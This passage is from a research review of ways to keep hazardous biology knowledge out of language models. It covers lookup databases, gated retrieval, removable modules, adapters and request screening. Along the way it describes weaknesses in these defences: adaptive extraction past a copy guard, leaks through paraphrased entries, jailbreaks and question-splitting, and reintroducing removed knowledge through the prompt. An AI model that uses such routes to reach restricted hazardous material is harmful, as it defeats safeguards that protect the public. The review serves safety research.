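The part in parentheses is a lookup. The researchers copied all 54.6 million facts into a database, and trained their models from scratch on the marked text with one change to the usual loss:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The last term is the probability the model gives token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. The multiplier mₜ is 0 for the value inside the lookup and the marker that closes it, and 1 for every other token. If the model gives the first token of Napoleon's birth date a probability of 1 percent, ordinary training adds 4.6 to the loss and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Here the 4.6 is multiplied by 0, so the weights don't change to predict that token.

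The date appears again after the lookup, and this time it counts toward the training loss. By then the date is in the model's context, so the model can predict it by copying. The entity and the relation also count toward the loss, so the model learns to look up Napoleon's birth date when it needs it. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of masking on medical words, but their models had no way to look the words up.

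When a user asks when Napoleon was born, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup, and writes "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". Software then pauses the model and compares this query with the entries in the database. The wording needn't match exactly, so "Birthday" would also work. If an entry is similar enough, the software inserts its value, and otherwise it inserts "unknown". The model then continues the sentence.

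Zhao and colleagues tested the models in three ways. FactScore is the share of claims in model-written biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, a model finishes a factual sentence, and in PopQA, it answers questions about obscure people and things. The table shows the results for models with 382 million weights, along with Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many.

| Model | FactScore (%) | T-REx (%) | PopQA (%) |
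|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory, with database | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Limited memory, without database | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the small model came close to Llama 2 on two tests and easily beat it on obscure facts. It did as well as the standard model on tests of general language understanding, although both were only a little better than guessing on several of them. The researchers trained other versions that moved only some of the facts to the database, starting with those hardest for a standard model to learn. Accuracy rose each time they moved more facts, and was highest when they moved them all. The lookups take extra tokens, so training took about 1.7 times as much computation and answering took 2.2 times as long per token.

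### Forgetting by deletion

If a fact is only in the database, a developer can make the model forget it by deleting a row. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The aim is to make the model forget 5 percent of the questions, so that it behaves like a model that never trained on them. A statistical test compares the two models' answers, and by convention a p-value above 0.05 means the test detected no significant difference.

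For a model with a billion weights, deleting the entries passed the test (p = 0.31) and did not reduce the model's usefulness on other questions. NPO, an unlearning method that changes the weights, also passed (p = 0.14), but the model's usefulness score fell from 0.60 to 0.45. With RMU, the model kept most of its usefulness but failed the test by a wide margin.

This was an easy case for deletion. The facts were invented, so the model couldn't have learned them elsewhere, and the researchers had marked up the entire set, so they knew which rows to delete. The billion-weight model was also an ordinary Llama model that they had taught to use lookups. Deleting rows could not remove what Llama had learned in pretraining, which was still in its weights.

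Facts in the database can be changed as well as deleted. The researchers altered some facts and asked questions that required the model to look up several facts, one after another. After some training on this kind of question, the 382-million-weight model answered 69.6 percent correctly, compared with 61.8 percent for the best rival editing method, which used a much larger model. The benchmark supplied a database with all the right facts, so real use would be harder.

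### Searching with the model's own vectors

Much knowledge doesn't fit into an entity, a relation and a value the way Napoleon's birth date does. The same Cornell group's second model, *Co-LMLM*, stores short pieces of free text, each linked to its source document. To look up a fact, the model produces a special marker rather than a query in words, and the software searches the store using the model's internal vector at that marker. The software then inserts the closest entry, and the model continues writing.

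The model has to learn to produce useful vectors. For each fact in the training text, a second model writes a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Training moves the vector at the fact's position closer to the vector for its own question and farther from the vectors for other questions. This training runs alongside ordinary next-token training, with the same masking of the facts.

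The largest version had 360 million weights and was trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, then on a mix of those pages and Wikipedia. The next table compares it with a standard model trained on the same text. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and SimpleQA consists of short, deliberately difficult questions. For the last column, the researchers stopped the model from starting a lookup.

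| Test | Standard model (%) | Co-LMLM (%) | Co-LMLM, lookups blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The SimpleQA score is about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Because the test is meant to measure what models remember, this comparison is better evidence of the value of a store than of the small model's ability. On general language tests, Co-LMLM and the standard model both scored about 55 percent.

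The paper's most useful experiment for the proposal added ordinary retrieval by putting whole Wikipedia passages in the context. Co-LMLM scored 86.5 percent on T-REx, compared with 86.4 percent for the standard model, and did better than the standard model on the other three question sets. Training a model not to memorize facts had evidently not harmed its ability to read them, at least for questions with short answers.

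Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes came from the search. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. In 32 it retrieved the wrong thing, in 12 it never looked up the right fact, and in one it had the answer but didn't use it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, it found Bob Woodward, but the question meant a different book with the same title. Forcing the model to look something up before every answer corrected 101 answers across the whole test but made 63 right answers wrong.

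Searching with internal vectors is a problem for a developer who also wants to train values. The keys in the store are vectors the model produced at the end of pretraining. Further training changes the model's vectors, so they may no longer match the keys, and the paper leaves open how to update the store. The developer of the biology assistant might have to rebuild the index after each round of post-training. A search engine that matches text wouldn't have this problem.

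### What survives a deletion

A model can still answer correctly after a fact is deleted from its store, either because its weights hold the fact or because something else in the store supplies it. To tell which, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, asked Zhao's 382-million-weight model each question with the database intact, then with the fact deleted, and then with the fact deleted and retrieval turned off.

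They ran 12,228 such deletions, covering 2,038 entries with six ways of asking about each. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time, or in 14 cases. With retrieval on, it did so more often, and the rate depended on what else was in the database:

| Database | Deleted answers still given (%) |
|---|---|
| The one released with the model | 0.7 |
| Small test databases, plain facts only | 3.7 |
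| Same facts under other names | 6.2 |
| Similar facts with different answers added | 7.2 |
| Differently worded facts with the same answer added | 13.6 |

In one test, researchers deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States. The database still listed Washington as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The search returned that entry, and the model gave the right answer. The deletion procedure also removed entries that used other names for the same entity and relation, but it missed this one because "Government of United States" was a separate entity.

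The results behind the averages vary widely. The model recovered 45.6 percent of the deleted answers on direct questions about countries, with differently worded facts in the database. The 13.6 percent figure includes a database about politicians on which the model answered almost nothing correctly even before any deletion. Without that database, the rate is about 20 percent. The 0.7 percent figure for the released database comes from only 100 facts.

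One setting probably raised all these rates by making the software return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. In a database of 100 or 200 facts, the closest remaining entry may happen to have the same answer, which could explain why the model recovered some answers even from the plain databases. A store that returned nothing in such cases would probably leak less, but Raeesi and Roed did not vary this setting.

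For hazardous material, deleting or restricting one document isn't enough. If the administrator of the biology assistant's store withdraws a protocol, a review article that summarizes its main step may still be in the open part, and a good search engine will find it. The administrator has to look for everything that would answer the same question, including paraphrases, which are harder to find than copies.

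### Ignorance or broken output?

The audit's figure of 0.11 percent suggests that the model retained almost no facts, which seems hard to reconcile with Zhao's own results. Without its database, the same model still completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx sentences, about three-quarters of the standard model's score.

Much of the difference comes from the tests. One T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a model that has never heard of Sahni could guess the expected answer, "actor". T-REx also counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first five words of the output, whereas the audit required the whole output to match. Looser scoring would have found more leakage, because on one set of questions about countries, the audited model's outputs with retrieval off contained an average of 18 percent of the words in the correct answers, yet none counted as correct.

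The model also kept some facts by design. When the database had no match for a T-REx question, Zhao and colleagues let the model answer from its weights, because the fact might be common knowledge that had not been moved to the database. They acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

Turning retrieval off can also break the output of a model whose weights contain the answer. This model learned to copy the value each lookup returns. In the audit's example with retrieval off, the lookup returned "unknown". Zhao and colleagues note that they never trained the model to handle that word, so it might copy "unknown" into its answer whatever its weights contain. Blocking lookups, as the researchers did with Co-LMLM, avoids this problem but makes the model state facts without lookups, which it was not trained to do.

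The audit's figure therefore probably understates what the weights hold, and the T-REx score overstates it. To find out by how much, researchers would need the T-REx score of a similar model that has never read the facts, and none of these papers includes such a model. Co-LMLM's biographies show how misleading the scores can be. With lookups blocked, Co-LMLM should have known less than the standard model, yet a larger share of its claims was correct, perhaps because they were vaguer.

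Tests that don't rely on the model's answers give some further evidence. Zhao and colleagues tracked how well a model could predict the masked values as they fine-tuned it on the invented authors. An ordinary model quickly learned to predict them, but the masked model did not. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights to forget which countries 15 cities are in while still answering from a supplied passage. A simple classifier reading the activity at one layer could identify the right fact 93 percent of the time before the training and 6.7 percent afterward, no better than guessing. In a comparison model trained only to use the passage, the classifier still succeeded 88.5 percent of the time, so learning to read from the context doesn't make a model forget. But the test covered only 15 facts, and the information could survive at other layers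 or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

None of these papers reports a relearning attack, which would be the most informative test for anyone worried about stolen weights. Deeb and Roger's test for hidden knowledge would work well here, run on the masked facts with lookups turned off. Masking gives some reason for concern because it resisted relearning much less well than token removal did in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

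Facts can also get into the weights through mistakes in the marking. In a check of 25 documents, Co-LMLM's software missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6 percent. The model then trains on a missed fact as it would on any other text. If the misses were random, a fact that appeared in 100 documents would be missed two or three times. That hardly matters when the goal is to make a small model more accurate, but it might matter when the fact is a dangerous detail. Some of the questions written for training also revealed facts from elsewhere in the document.

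### Larger models and other kinds of knowledge

The limited memory models trained from scratch all have fewer than 400 million weights. Singh and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, but they used ordinary retrieval and did not try to keep whole subjects out of training. On multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more in models that were larger or had trained on more text. If that pattern continues, a capable model would benefit more from the laboratory's documents than these small ones. The store also did not need to be huge, since one with a single token per model weight typically gave about nine-tenths of the largest benefit.

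*Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) works at a larger scale, with a different kind of memory. It pairs a small language model with a second network of up to 6.9 billion weights that learns to imitate the results of searching a store. With this network attached, a version of Pythia with 410 million weights outperformed one with 12 billion. This is good evidence that a developer can build knowledge and general ability separately, even at that scale. But the memory is itself a set of weights, so nobody can read an entry, check its source or delete it.

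The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have 6.9 billion weights, match the proposal more closely, since they could still use hazardous information when a passage supplied it. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it shows that a model can find and apply a stated fact, but not that it can help someone through a week of laboratory work.

The kind of knowledge matters at least as much as the size of the model. Nearly all these tests ask for a name, a date, a place or an occupation. Zhao and colleagues found no obvious way to mark anything more complex, and Co-LMLM's free-text entries are meant to be as short as possible. Each step in a laboratory protocol depends on the one before and on conditions the author may not have written down. A store can hold the written protocol as an ordinary document, but the judgment needed to carry it out must come from the model's weights or from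 the scientist.

Masking also leaves an outline of the missing knowledge in the weights. The model doesn't learn Napoleon's birth date, but it learns that he has one and when to look it up. This helps the laboratory, because an assistant that has learned which temperature or concentration to look up will search better than one that was never trained on the terms. But someone who stole the weights could use the same outline to work out which details to look for elsewhere. Removing the outline would require filtering out the surrounding text too, and then the assistant might not request the right facts from the store.

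## How does gated retrieval compare with other ways of limiting access?

The vaccine laboratory, but not the student, should be able to read the store's restricted documents. The developer can enforce this by controlling who can retrieve them from the store. The developer could instead train the restricted knowledge into a part of the weights that is active only for the laboratory, or leave it in every copy of the model and screen each user's requests, which is the usual practice today.

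### One request through the gate

Suppose the laboratory's scientist asks how long a safety cabinet must stay closed after a virus spill.

1. The software identifies her. She logs in through the laboratory's account, and the developer has already checked her identity and her biosafety certificate.
2. The software looks up what she may read. Every entry in the store has a label listing the groups with permission, and she belongs to some of those groups.
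3. It searches only the entries she may read and copies the best matches into the context.
4. It logs her name, the time, her question and which entries it returned.
5. The model reads the passages and answers.
6. When the task ends, the software removes the passages from the context.

A commercial identity check costs under $2 per user, according to Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). The check mainly deters misuse and gives investigators a name afterward, so for the most hazardous material Wybitul would rely on existing certificates for handling dangerous pathogens. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out risk levels, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. If the log copies the retrieved text, it becomes a second store to protect.

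Many systems search first and check permissions afterward. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites a study in which this order exposed unauthorized text on 86.1 percent of queries. In another system, leakage between customers fell from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries once the database enforced the permissions. Both results support checking permissions early, but their starting points are too far apart to combine into an estimate of the benefit.

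*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, by a different Liu (2026), reports a larger test of early checking, on an assistant that remembers conversations with many people. Each remembered item carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant learned it. An item enters the context only if one of its approved lists includes everyone now in the conversation. Across 10,000 simulated histories, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, while a search that ignored permissions put forbidden items into 82 percent of its contexts. Early checking also raised the share of relevant, permitted items among the top five results by 30 percentage points, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

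The zero is less impressive than it looks, since the software excludes forbidden items by rule and the simulation supplied reliable identities and labels. The rules for awkward cases are more useful:

- If the scientist brings the student into her conversation, the search returns only what both may read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) also argues for checking every participant.
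- If the software can't tell who is present, it returns only public entries.
- If the assistant writes a summary that draws on several entries and can't be split up, only people with permission for all of them may read it.
- If the developer withdraws a permission, the change takes effect the next time the software calls the model.

The rule about summaries matters most when the software clears the context, because the passage's contents may remain in a saved transcript or in the assistant's notes for next time. These records need the same restrictions as the original passage.

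### Where the gate leaks

Permission checks depend on correct labels. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that some defenses fail when 5 to 10 percent of the labels are wrong. Having an AI infer permissions doesn't solve this. One AI filter that judged what each user's role allowed was right 85 percent of the time and did worse overall than a simple fixed filter. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends enforcing permissions outside the language model and before the query runs. It also proposes separate checks on the subject of a question, the collection of data and the individual field. With field-level checks, the biology assistant's store could release a cleaning procedure while hiding the name of a strain's supplier.

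Deletion can also be incomplete. Many search systems mark an entry as deleted but leave its vector in the index until the next rebuild, and an attacker with access to the index may be able to reconstruct some of the text from that vector. Even after a full deletion, a similar entry may supply the same answer, as Raeesi and Roed found.

Once a passage is in the context, its contents are hard to keep from the user. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that blocked a model from copying its sources. The guard stopped all copying of 20 tokens or more, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still extracted 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from one model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends checking permissions again just before the text reaches the model. That check would catch a search error, but it would not stop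 a licensed user from selling what she reads or lending someone her login. Only 16 of the 118 papers in that survey considered an attacker who was an authorized user.

### Who grades the documents?

The five levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose are a starting point for labeling a biology store. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed the general idea of controlling hazardous biological data. The controls would affect an estimated 1 percent of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors. Pannu also told Axios, for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

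The levels rank data by its value for training, so they may not match what a person could do after reading it. A table of thousands of viral measurements could be valuable for training but almost useless to a reader, while a one-page protocol could be very useful to a reader but add little to training. The store's developer would have to regrade documents with a reader and an assistant in mind.

It's also unclear how much to restrict. NTI leaves open whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range of biology. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that restrictions could delay urgent work on a new virus. A store has an advantage over filtering alone here, because in an emergency the developer can open a set of entries by changing their labels, without training a new model.

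### Putting the knowledge in a removable module

The main alternative to a retrieval store is a removable module. The model learns the hazardous material, but training directs it into a separate set of weights that the developer can delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an early version called SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved some weights in every layer for biology, the subject they wanted to remove. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. While training on articles clearly about something else, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Articles their classifier was unsure about could change any weight. After training, they deleted the reserved weights by setting them permanently to zero.

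At the same level of general ability, SGTM removed more knowledge of biology than a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM needed about 6 percent more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge. In a relearning attack, restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for RMU.

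Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once with GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Their model has a large core MLP in each layer and a small extra MLP for each restricted subject. The layer adds their outputs together:

output = core(**x**) + *m*₁ · module₁(**x**) + *m*₂ · module₂(**x**) + …

Here **x** is the vector entering the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. In the main experiment, training worked like this:

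- On ordinary text, the core learns. One time in five, the software also switches on a random module and trains it, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module predict the next token together. The module always learns from the result, but the core and other shared weights learn from only about half of the batches.
- The modules for other subjects stay off and learn nothing.

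The model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, stood in for specialized code.

Roland and colleagues measured results with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

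A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. It doesn't mean the model knows 60 percent of virology, since much of the skill in predicting a paper is skill with English.

When a module was deleted, GRAM did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained without the data, and it kept its general performance. One training run replaced five. The modules also combined well, with virology performance staying the same when all four were on. Since each module can be on or off, the model has 16 possible configurations.

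GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers hid half the labels. GRAM trained its core and all its modules together on the unlabeled text, while filtering treated that text as harmless. On the removed subjects, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The researchers suggest that once labeled papers have made a module good at virology, unlabeled virology papers also mostly change that module, but they haven't confirmed this.

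That result may not carry over to a real filter. The researchers hid labels at random, but a keyword list consistently misses the same kinds of document, so the module would have no labeled examples of those kinds to start from. O'Brien's keyword list also missed far fewer than half of the relevant documents.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With the module off, larger models lost more of their virology ability relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But they were still better at virology than the smaller models, as Roland and colleagues note in their blog post. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

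Resistance to attack is less certain than these results suggest. The researchers tried to restore each removed subject with about half a million tokens of text, while O'Brien's team used roughly 600 times as much. They measured how well the model predicted text rather than how well it answered questions, and they don't know how post-training would affect the separation. A developer training values after pretraining would have to decide whether to do so with the virology module on, off or both, because the model might learn to handle virology requests well in one configuration and badly in another. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model.

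### Adapters and branched models

A simpler design starts with a filtered model and adds the restricted knowledge later through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, multiplies two thin matrices and adds the product to a large weight matrix. Developers train only the thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the large one.

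In Roland and colleagues' main comparison, LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM at every size. They did worse when the researchers switched on several at once. When labels were missing, the adapters' performance fell as much as filtering's did, because the base model had already learned the unlabeled material. The researchers warn that the small amount of restricted text they used favored adapters, which may lack the capacity for a larger subject.

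Adapters fit easily into a permission system. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) applies gated retrieval to weights instead of text, keeping one adapter for each restricted collection of documents. When a user asks a question, the software picks adapters based on how closely their documents match the question and whether the user has permission. If it picks more than one, it merges their answers. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) also builds access control into fine-tuned models and includes WMDP, the hazard test, among its four data sets.

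Kyle O'Brien has suggested branching a filtered model into two complete models. One would get ordinary post-training and serve more than 99 percent of users. The other would train on the removed material before post-training and serve registered users, such as biologists. He reasons that few people need expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so a general model with knowledge of the subject up to roughly the first year of a PhD may be good enough for everyone else.

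Roland and colleagues tested a version of this, with a fully trained copy for each subject, and it performed about as well as adapters. The drawback is cost, because the developer has to keep every copy available even if few people use it. A developer might be able to afford two copies but not sixteen. The second copy also needs its own post-training, so the developer would have to check that both models have the same values.

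### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require the developer to separate the data before or during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, which instead starts from a finished model that already has the hazardous knowledge. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

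The researchers added eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. They weakened the originals and trained the model further. Hazardous text could change only the new experts and the router, while general text trained the old experts with the new ones unavailable. They also trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used a light version of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

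They tested three models, two of which have 26 and 35 billion weights. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25 percent:

| Model | Original (%) | With the new experts (%) | Without them (%) | Without them, after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

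In Qwen3.5, the experts held most of the knowledge, since restoring them brought back 48 points. Scores on a general exam fell by about 5 points, mainly in biology and health. The separation was weaker in Intern-S2. Deleting the experts lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent before the RMU step, so suppression caused much of the final drop. The full version, meant for authorized users, had also lost more than 20 points, though post-training brought it back to 78.6 percent.

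Jin and colleagues emphasize that REX survives fine-tuning better than nine unlearning methods. After the same post-training, Qwen3.5 treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. But the researchers fine-tuned the REX model with its new experts attached, so that these could absorb any hazardous learning, and then deleted them. A developer would train the model this way. Someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, and would probably use hazardous text instead of a general mix without the life sciences. The comparison doesn't show how well REX would resist that kind of fine-tuning.

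### Screening requests

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and restrict who gets answers that use it. Under Wybitul's framework, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what proof a user needs for each. Basic biology might require no proof, a gene-editing protocol might require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the software checks the user's credentials. It can then refuse, explain which credential is missing, or allow a borderline answer and review it more closely.

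Refusing borderline requests by default would make it harder to get dangerous information by splitting a question into several innocent-looking ones, a tactic that current safeguards often miss. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded credentials for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests. Some legitimate researchers would be denied access because not every country issues the required certificates. Linking names to questions also creates a risk of surveillance.

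Wybitul considers separate models, modules and classifiers as ways to recognize restricted answers. With modules, the software would check permission whenever the virology module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. Wybitul presents this as theory, and GRAM doesn't do it, because its developer chooses which modules are on before the model runs.

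Anthropic's current arrangement is close to the classifier version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs for the two fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. On one test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, a gap the company attributes to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

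Earlier versions of screening blocked harmless requests and were vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they stopped too many harmless requests. Virology and toxicology stayed blocked, so a vaccine researcher would still have had trouble. A month earlier, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described the two models' return after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. A new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Screening was convenient because Anthropic could add the classifier without retraining the model, but the knowledge was still there for another jailbreak to reach.

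### The options side by side

The table assumes that the developer keeps stores, modules and adapters apart from the main weights. None of these designs protects the knowledge from a thief who copies those parts along with the weights. Revoking access also can't take back what a user has already read.

| Option | What a thief of the main weights gains | Cost of revoking access | Fineness of control | Depth of expertise | Fitness for open-weight release | Largest test |
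|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated retrieval with a filtered model | General knowledge and any leftovers | Change a permission | One entry or field | Good for stated facts, unknown for laboratory judgment | Good, if the store stays private | 6.9 billion weights, given hazardous passages without a gate |
| Modules (SGTM, GRAM) | About what a filtered model knows | Switch off a module | A whole subject | Learned from the subject's literature, tested only by prediction | Good, after deleting the modules | 5 billion weights |
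| Adapters on a filtered model | What the filtered model knows | Stop loading an adapter | A subject or collection | Similar to modules in small tests | Good, without the adapters | 5 billion weights |
| Relocated experts (REX) | General knowledge and a larger residue | Move the user to the public version | A whole subject | Near the original after post-training | Promising, but resistance to attack is unclear | About 35 billion weights |
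| Two branched models | Depends on which model the thief takes | Move the user to the general model | One fixed set of subjects per model | Probably high, given enough further training | Good for the general model | 800 million weights |
| Screening one full model (Fable and Mythos) | Everything | Change the account's status | Kinds of request and kinds of user | Everything the model has learned | Poor, since users can remove the safeguards | Commercial models in use |

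No experiment has compared gated retrieval with modules on the same model and the same restricted text, so the entries on depth of expertise rest partly on argument. The argument for modules is that training can connect thousands of scattered details, as it did with the hidden city, while a search returns a few passages at a time. GRAM's virology module learned from about 40 million tokens. In the LessWrong discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues, someone pointed out that a model without the module would have to read millions of tokens of virology in its context to compensate. That would slow down an attacker, but also a vetted laboratory whose assistant had only a store.

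The case for retrieval is stronger when exact wording matters or the facts change, because people can trace and correct each entry. Nobody can trace or correct individual entries in a module, or use one to give a laboratory access to just a single procedure. Researchers could compare the two methods by training a model on filtered data, giving it the same virology papers as a retrievable store and as a module, and having specialists grade its help on long laboratory tasks.

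A developer could also combine an adapter with gated retrieval. The adapter could teach the laboratory's assistant the virology vocabulary and background that filtering removed, while the protocols stayed in the gated store. Someone who stole the adapter would get that background but not the protocols, provided the developer had also kept the protocols out of the adapter's training text.

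## What does ignorance protect against once a model can search and reason?

The permission check controls only what the software retrieves from the store. The student can still paste in a restricted paper she finds on a public website, or an assistant with a web search tool might fetch it for her. A capable assistant might also work out some of the missing details. Filtering therefore protects the public only to the extent that the missing knowledge is hard to find or derive.

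### The open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* tested what happens when someone supplies the missing text. O'Brien's team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the WMDP papers. Each question was meant to have one correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract. A non-expert was meant to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The team tested the models closed-book, then open-book with the abstract in their context.

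The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when given the abstract. Filtered models that had also been through circuit breaking mostly failed, even though the abstract contained the answer. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract.

The questions were trivial for anyone holding the abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can read about a subject it never studied, not that it would help a person do something he couldn't do alone. In 2025 O'Brien thought the danger was limited because someone with a search tool could use it without the model. He has since said that he was judging by the chatbots of the time. By the fall of 2026 he was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran his experiments, even though he already knew how to program. A person with 50 papers and no laboratory training might also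 gain a good deal from a model that can compare the papers and adapt their methods. The test can't measure that because it used only one abstract per question.

### Could a developer switch the block on and off?

The vaccine laboratory and someone who has obtained the same protocol to misuse it both need an assistant that can use a protocol it has never learned. If the developer leaves the model able to read such text, it can help both. Circuit breaking stops the misuser but also makes the laboratory's document store useless.

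*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested several unlearning methods and found that they often left a model unable to use a removed fact even when the prompt contained the correct answer. Modified versions that also trained the model to use facts supplied by a user preserved this ability and removed facts about as effectively. So developers have some choice about whether a model that lacks a fact can use it when it appears in the prompt.

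The developer might want to make that choice separately for each user. Circuit breaking trains small sets of added weights, so the software could in principle load them for the student and leave them out for the laboratory. A student who pasted in a hazardous protocol would then get nothing useful, while the laboratory could work with the same text. GRAM's modules don't allow this, because turning off the virology module leaves something close to a filtered model, and filtered models read supplied passages well.

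None of these experiments tried a block that depends on the user. It would have to let the student's ordinary questions through, which may be difficult when a textbook page on viruses shares a lot of vocabulary with a dangerous protocol. A classifier that screens the conversation could do much the same job, and it could give a plain refusal where circuit breaking gives incoherent text. But the block would act inside the model, so it might catch requests that a separate classifier misclassifies. It would add little protection to a downloaded model, because the person running the model could delete the added weights.

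### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

The general form of this problem predates the open-book test. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself control what the model does, because a user can put the knowledge back through the context. They call this ununlearning, and the term also covers knowledge the model never had. In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is the forbidden material. The attacker looks for a prompt such that

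M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, in other words, the unlearned model responds to the forbidden material about as the original would.

Their argument rests on a distinction between axioms, the basic facts a model knows, and theorems, the concepts it can build from them. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and a zebra is big and striped, and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that the model can't reason about tigers. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" too, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

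The same reasoning applies to a weapon. A user can describe what the weapon should do without naming it, and a model that knows enough general chemistry may be able to work out the rest. Since this works against a model that never saw the forbidden text, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no improvement in unlearning can solve the problem. Developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

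They don't expect such filters to be reliable either. Whether a request is dangerous can depend on what came before it, and an attacker can split a task into harmless-looking pieces. Also, if a model refuses to explain one chemical recipe but explains a dozen similar ones, the user learns which one is dangerous.

*UnUnlearning* is a short argument with no experiments, and its example of defining a tiger makes the attacker's job look easier than it often is. Anyone can define a tiger in a sentence because the word labels features the model has already learned. But a laboratory protocol contains measured quantities, and a user who could state them all in the prompt would already have the protocol. The argument is therefore weaker when the model lacks some of the parts that make up a concept than when a filter has removed the concept but kept its parts.

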